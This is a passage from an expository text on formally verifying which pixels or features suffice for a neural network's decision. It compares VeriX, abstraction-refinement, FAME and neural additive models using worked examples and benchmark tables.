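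*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the second approach with a network that has three inputs, three hidden neurons and two classes. For the input (0, 1, 1), class 1 scores 15 and class 2 scores 46, so the output is class 2. To test whether the second and third inputs suffice, the verifier fixes both at 1 and lets the first vary from 0 to 1. The first hidden neuron multiplies the inputs by 2, 2 and 1, so its value lies between 3 and 5. The second also lies between 3 and 5, and the third between 6 and 7. Class 1 weights these neurons by 2, 1 and 1, so its score lies between 15 and 22. Class 2 scores at least 46, so changing the first input within this range cannot alter the output.

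The same example shows how a smaller network can be used in place of a larger one. The table gives the score ranges after merging some of the hidden neurons. The merged neurons share one range that is wide enough to cover all of them.

| Hidden neurons | Inputs fixed | Class 1 | Class 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All separate | Second and third | 15–22 | 46–55 | Proved |
| All three merged | Second and third | 12–28 | 31–59 | Proved |
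| All three merged | Third only | 4–28 | 17–59 | Not proved |
| First two merged | Third only | 8–22 | 37–55 | Proved |

In the third row the ranges overlap, so the verifier cannot prove that the third input suffices. It has not found a counterexample either, and the last row shows that none exists. The overlap comes only from the wide ranges. (This way of merging is a simplification that works here but not for every network. The actual method removes the merged neurons and adds the full range of their contributions to the next layer.)

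A verifier is incomplete if it can return "don't know" for a true claim. When it can't prove that a pixel can vary without changing the classifier's decision, the search keeps that pixel in the explanation. The explanation may therefore include more pixels than it needs, but those pixels always suffice for the decision within the region.

### Three ways to find the pixels

VeriX, introduced by Wu, Wu and Barrett in 2023, applies the deletion procedure to images, using a verifier instead of the solver. It starts with the pixels the output is least sensitive to, since these are the most likely to be dispensable. A 28 by 28 image takes 784 queries, one per pixel. A later version, VeriX+, uses fewer queries by trying to free whole blocks of pixels at once and splitting a block in half when that fails.

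The abstraction-refinement method of Bassan and colleagues makes each query cheaper. For each pixel, it proceeds as follows:

1. Merge neurons that behave alike, so that at first only 10% of the original number remain.
2. Ask whether the output is safe if this pixel is freed too. If the small network proves it, free the pixel.
3. If not, take the counterexample for the small network and run it on the original one. If the output changes there as well, the pixel has to stay.
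4. If it doesn't change, the merging is to blame. Restore another 10% of the neurons and ask again, if necessary until the original network is back.

Saturation makes the gradient uninformative, but it also makes neurons easier to merge. Many neurons whose output has levelled off near 1 behave almost identically, so merging them loses little precision.

The method was tested on handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The digit network had seven hidden layers of 200 neurons, and the other two networks each had two convolutional layers followed by a few ordinary ones. The table gives the average time per image for deletion on the original network and for the new method. The last two columns show how often explanations from Anchor and SIS were sufficient within the same region.

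| Images | Size | ε | Original network | Abstraction-refinement | Anchor sufficient | SIS sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 28 × 28 | 0.01 | 208 s | 122 s | 25% | 22% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 0.001 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 3% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | 32 × 32 | 0.01 | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 17% | 6% |

Both verified methods produce the same explanation given enough time, so the new one's only advantage is speed. With time limits of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 seconds, it reduced the explanations to an average of 204, 308 and 231 pixels, compared with 409, 449 and 502 for deletion on the original network.

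The results in the SIS column confirm on real images what the two-pixel example suggested. Every SIS explanation passes its own fill test, yet on each dataset at least three quarters of them were not provably sufficient, even though the omitted pixels could barely change. If the verifier failed to settle some of these cases, the true failure rates are lower. The heuristics were also not always faster than the method with a guarantee. Anchor took about a second or less per image, but SIS took 323 seconds on the digits, more than twice as long as the guaranteed method.

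This comparison covers tools that return a set of pixels. It doesn't include gradient saliency maps, which would first need a threshold for which pixels count as bright, so its percentages can't be used as failure rates for those maps.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that frees many pixels at once. This is risky because changes that are harmless alone can together change the classifier's decision. To prevent this, the method calculates, for each rival class, a linear upper limit on how far that class's score could exceed the original class's. At the image itself this limit should be below zero, and its distance from zero is the safety margin. The method also calculates the most that each pixel could raise the limit by varying within ε. A group of pixels can vary freely if the sum of these increases stays within the margin for every rival class.

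In the paper's example, two rivals have budgets of 10 and 20. Freeing the first of three pixels would use 2 and 8 of those budgets, the second 7 and 4, and the third 3 and 3. FAME starts with the third pixel because its largest share of either budget is only 30%. It can then free the first, which brings the totals to 5 and 11. Adding the second would raise the first total to 12, above the budget of 10, so that pixel stays fixed for now.

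The limits are loose at first because they allow for every pixel changing at once. FAME therefore calculates them for cases where only a certain number of pixels change, frees the largest group it can, and repeats the process with tighter limits. When it can free no more groups, it tests the remaining pixels individually. To find a truly minimal explanation, it then searches for counterexamples that prove some pixels necessary and uses VeriX+ with an exact verifier to check the rest.

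The next table gives the average number of features in the explanation and the time per image for VeriX+ and for FAME before and after this last step. The averages leave out images whose output couldn't change anywhere in the region, since these need no fixed pixels.

| Network | VeriX+ | FAME without the exact step | FAME with the exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 / 13.9 s | 225 / 8.8 s | 224 / 13.7 s |
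| Digits, convolutional | 160 / 56.7 s | 122 / 5.6 s | 114 / 33.8 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 / 56.2 s | 333 / 5.3 s | 333 / 9.3 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 / 185.0 s | 322 / 7.4 s | 322 / 138.1 s |

Boumazouza and colleagues write that FAME consistently produces smaller explanations, but on the fully connected traffic-sign network they were about 6% larger. The speedup is clearer, reaching a factor of 25 on the last network without the exact step. These networks are tiny, however. The fully connected ones have two hidden layers of ten neurons each, and the traffic-sign networks distinguish only the ten most common of 43 signs.

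These explanations are long. Even the smallest average, 114 pixels, is about 15% of a digit image. Looking at 114 pixels is easier than reading 114 loan features, but a person can hardly check what each pixel contributes.

### How large a network can be

The hardest network in the FAME experiments was ResNet-2B, which has five convolutional and two ordinary layers and was trained on CIFAR-10. Exact methods timed out or ran out of memory, so they established no minimal explanation. FAME without the exact step finished on every image. A single round freed only about 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels, while repeated rounds freed 476 on average and took 32 minutes per image on a data-centre graphics processor. The proven explanation still contained more than half of the image, and it is unknown how many of those pixels the network needs. For the complete procedure, the paper reports an average of only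 241 freed pixels. The final step can add to the freed pixels but not remove any, so this lower average presumably comes from a different set of images.

In these experiments, exact answers were limited to small networks with a few layers, while proofs that don't guarantee minimality were possible for a network like ResNet-2B. The network in the tumour example is far larger than either. Image classifiers of that kind commonly take 224 by 224 pixels, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) states that verification does not yet scale to state-of-the-art models. Two of its researchers, Bassan and Guy Katz, also took part in the FAME and abstraction-refinement work, so they have good reason to be hopeful about verification.

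Another option is to choose a model that is easier to check. A neural additive model has a separate small network for each feature and adds up their outputs:

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

The verifier can then compute how far each feature alone could lower the score within ε, and sort the features by that amount. Suppose the score is 1.0 above the threshold and four features could lower it by 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Freeing the first two could lower the score by at most 0.5, which leaves the output safe, but freeing a third could lower it by at least 1.1. The two features still fixed therefore form an explanation, and no smaller one exists. If deletion happened to free the 0.9 feature first, it could not free any other and would end up with an explanation of three features.

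On three tabular datasets about breast cancer and credit, this method found explanations averaging 4.0, 3.8 and 5.6 features. Ordinary deletion, starting with the least sensitive features, averaged 16.3, 3.8 and 9.5. The new method was much faster on two datasets but slower on the third (318 seconds against 250).

People often interpret additive models by plotting each small network's output at a series of points. Bassan and colleagues tested how safe that is by replacing every verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. On the two credit datasets, only 31% and 25% of the resulting explanations were provably sufficient. A narrow dip between two samples can change the output without appearing in the plot.

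Features can't interact in this structure. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, add small networks that each take a group of features. They prove that finding the smallest sufficient set is then as hard, in the worst case, as it is for neural networks in general, even if the groups are small. The problem becomes manageable again if the groups overlap little, or under a stricter definition of sufficiency that lets a shared feature take different values in different groups at the same time.

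In one of their examples, two groups share a free feature. When the feature is 0, the groups contribute −2 and 3, and when it is 1, they contribute 3 and −2. The total is 1 either way, so the output is safe. The explanation still fails the stricter test, which also includes the impossible case in which both groups contribute −2. Explanations that pass this test are always sufficient, but they may include features that could be dropped. Refaeli and colleagues report that their explanations were still significantly smaller than those from earlier algorithms.

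None of this helps much with photographs. A purely additive model would have to recognise a dog by adding up a separate score for each pixel. Scoring pixels in groups could make the model realistic, but the groups needed for that would bring the difficulty back.

### What a small epsilon leaves unproved

The guarantees above hold only for very small changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is common, one step on the usual 256-shade scale is about 0.004. The ε of 0.05 in FAME's digit experiments allows a change of up to 12 shades, and the 0.01 for traffic signs allows up to two. Bassan and colleagues used 0.001 for CIFAR-10 because the network was not very robust. That is a quarter of one shade, so an ordinary image file with 256 shades can't store any image in the region except the instance itself.

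In the Anchor and SIS results, the counterexamples for digits and traffic signs are images that a person couldn't tell from the original, so nobody can dismiss them as bizarre inputs. The CIFAR-10 counterexamples, however, may exist only as numbers inside a computer.

If the region is small, the explanation can also leave out the pixel that matters most. In the example with x and z, the output can't change as long as ε is 1.5 or less, because x stays at 0.5 or above. The empty set then counts as sufficient, so the explanation contains no pixels, although lowering x to 0 would change the output. Gradients have the same problem on a smaller scale, since a gradient describes what happens as ε shrinks towards zero.

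The guarantee also does not carry over to other photographs, because even two pictures of the same stop sign, taken a second apart, will usually differ by more than two shades at many pixels, including some that the explanation fixes.

Enlarging ε makes the claim stronger, because a set that suffices for a large region also suffices for every smaller one inside it. But fewer sets pass, so the explanations grow. A fast verifier also calculates wider ranges, so it returns "don't know" more often. A provider that shows someone a set of pixels could at least run the query with increasing values of ε and report the largest that passed.
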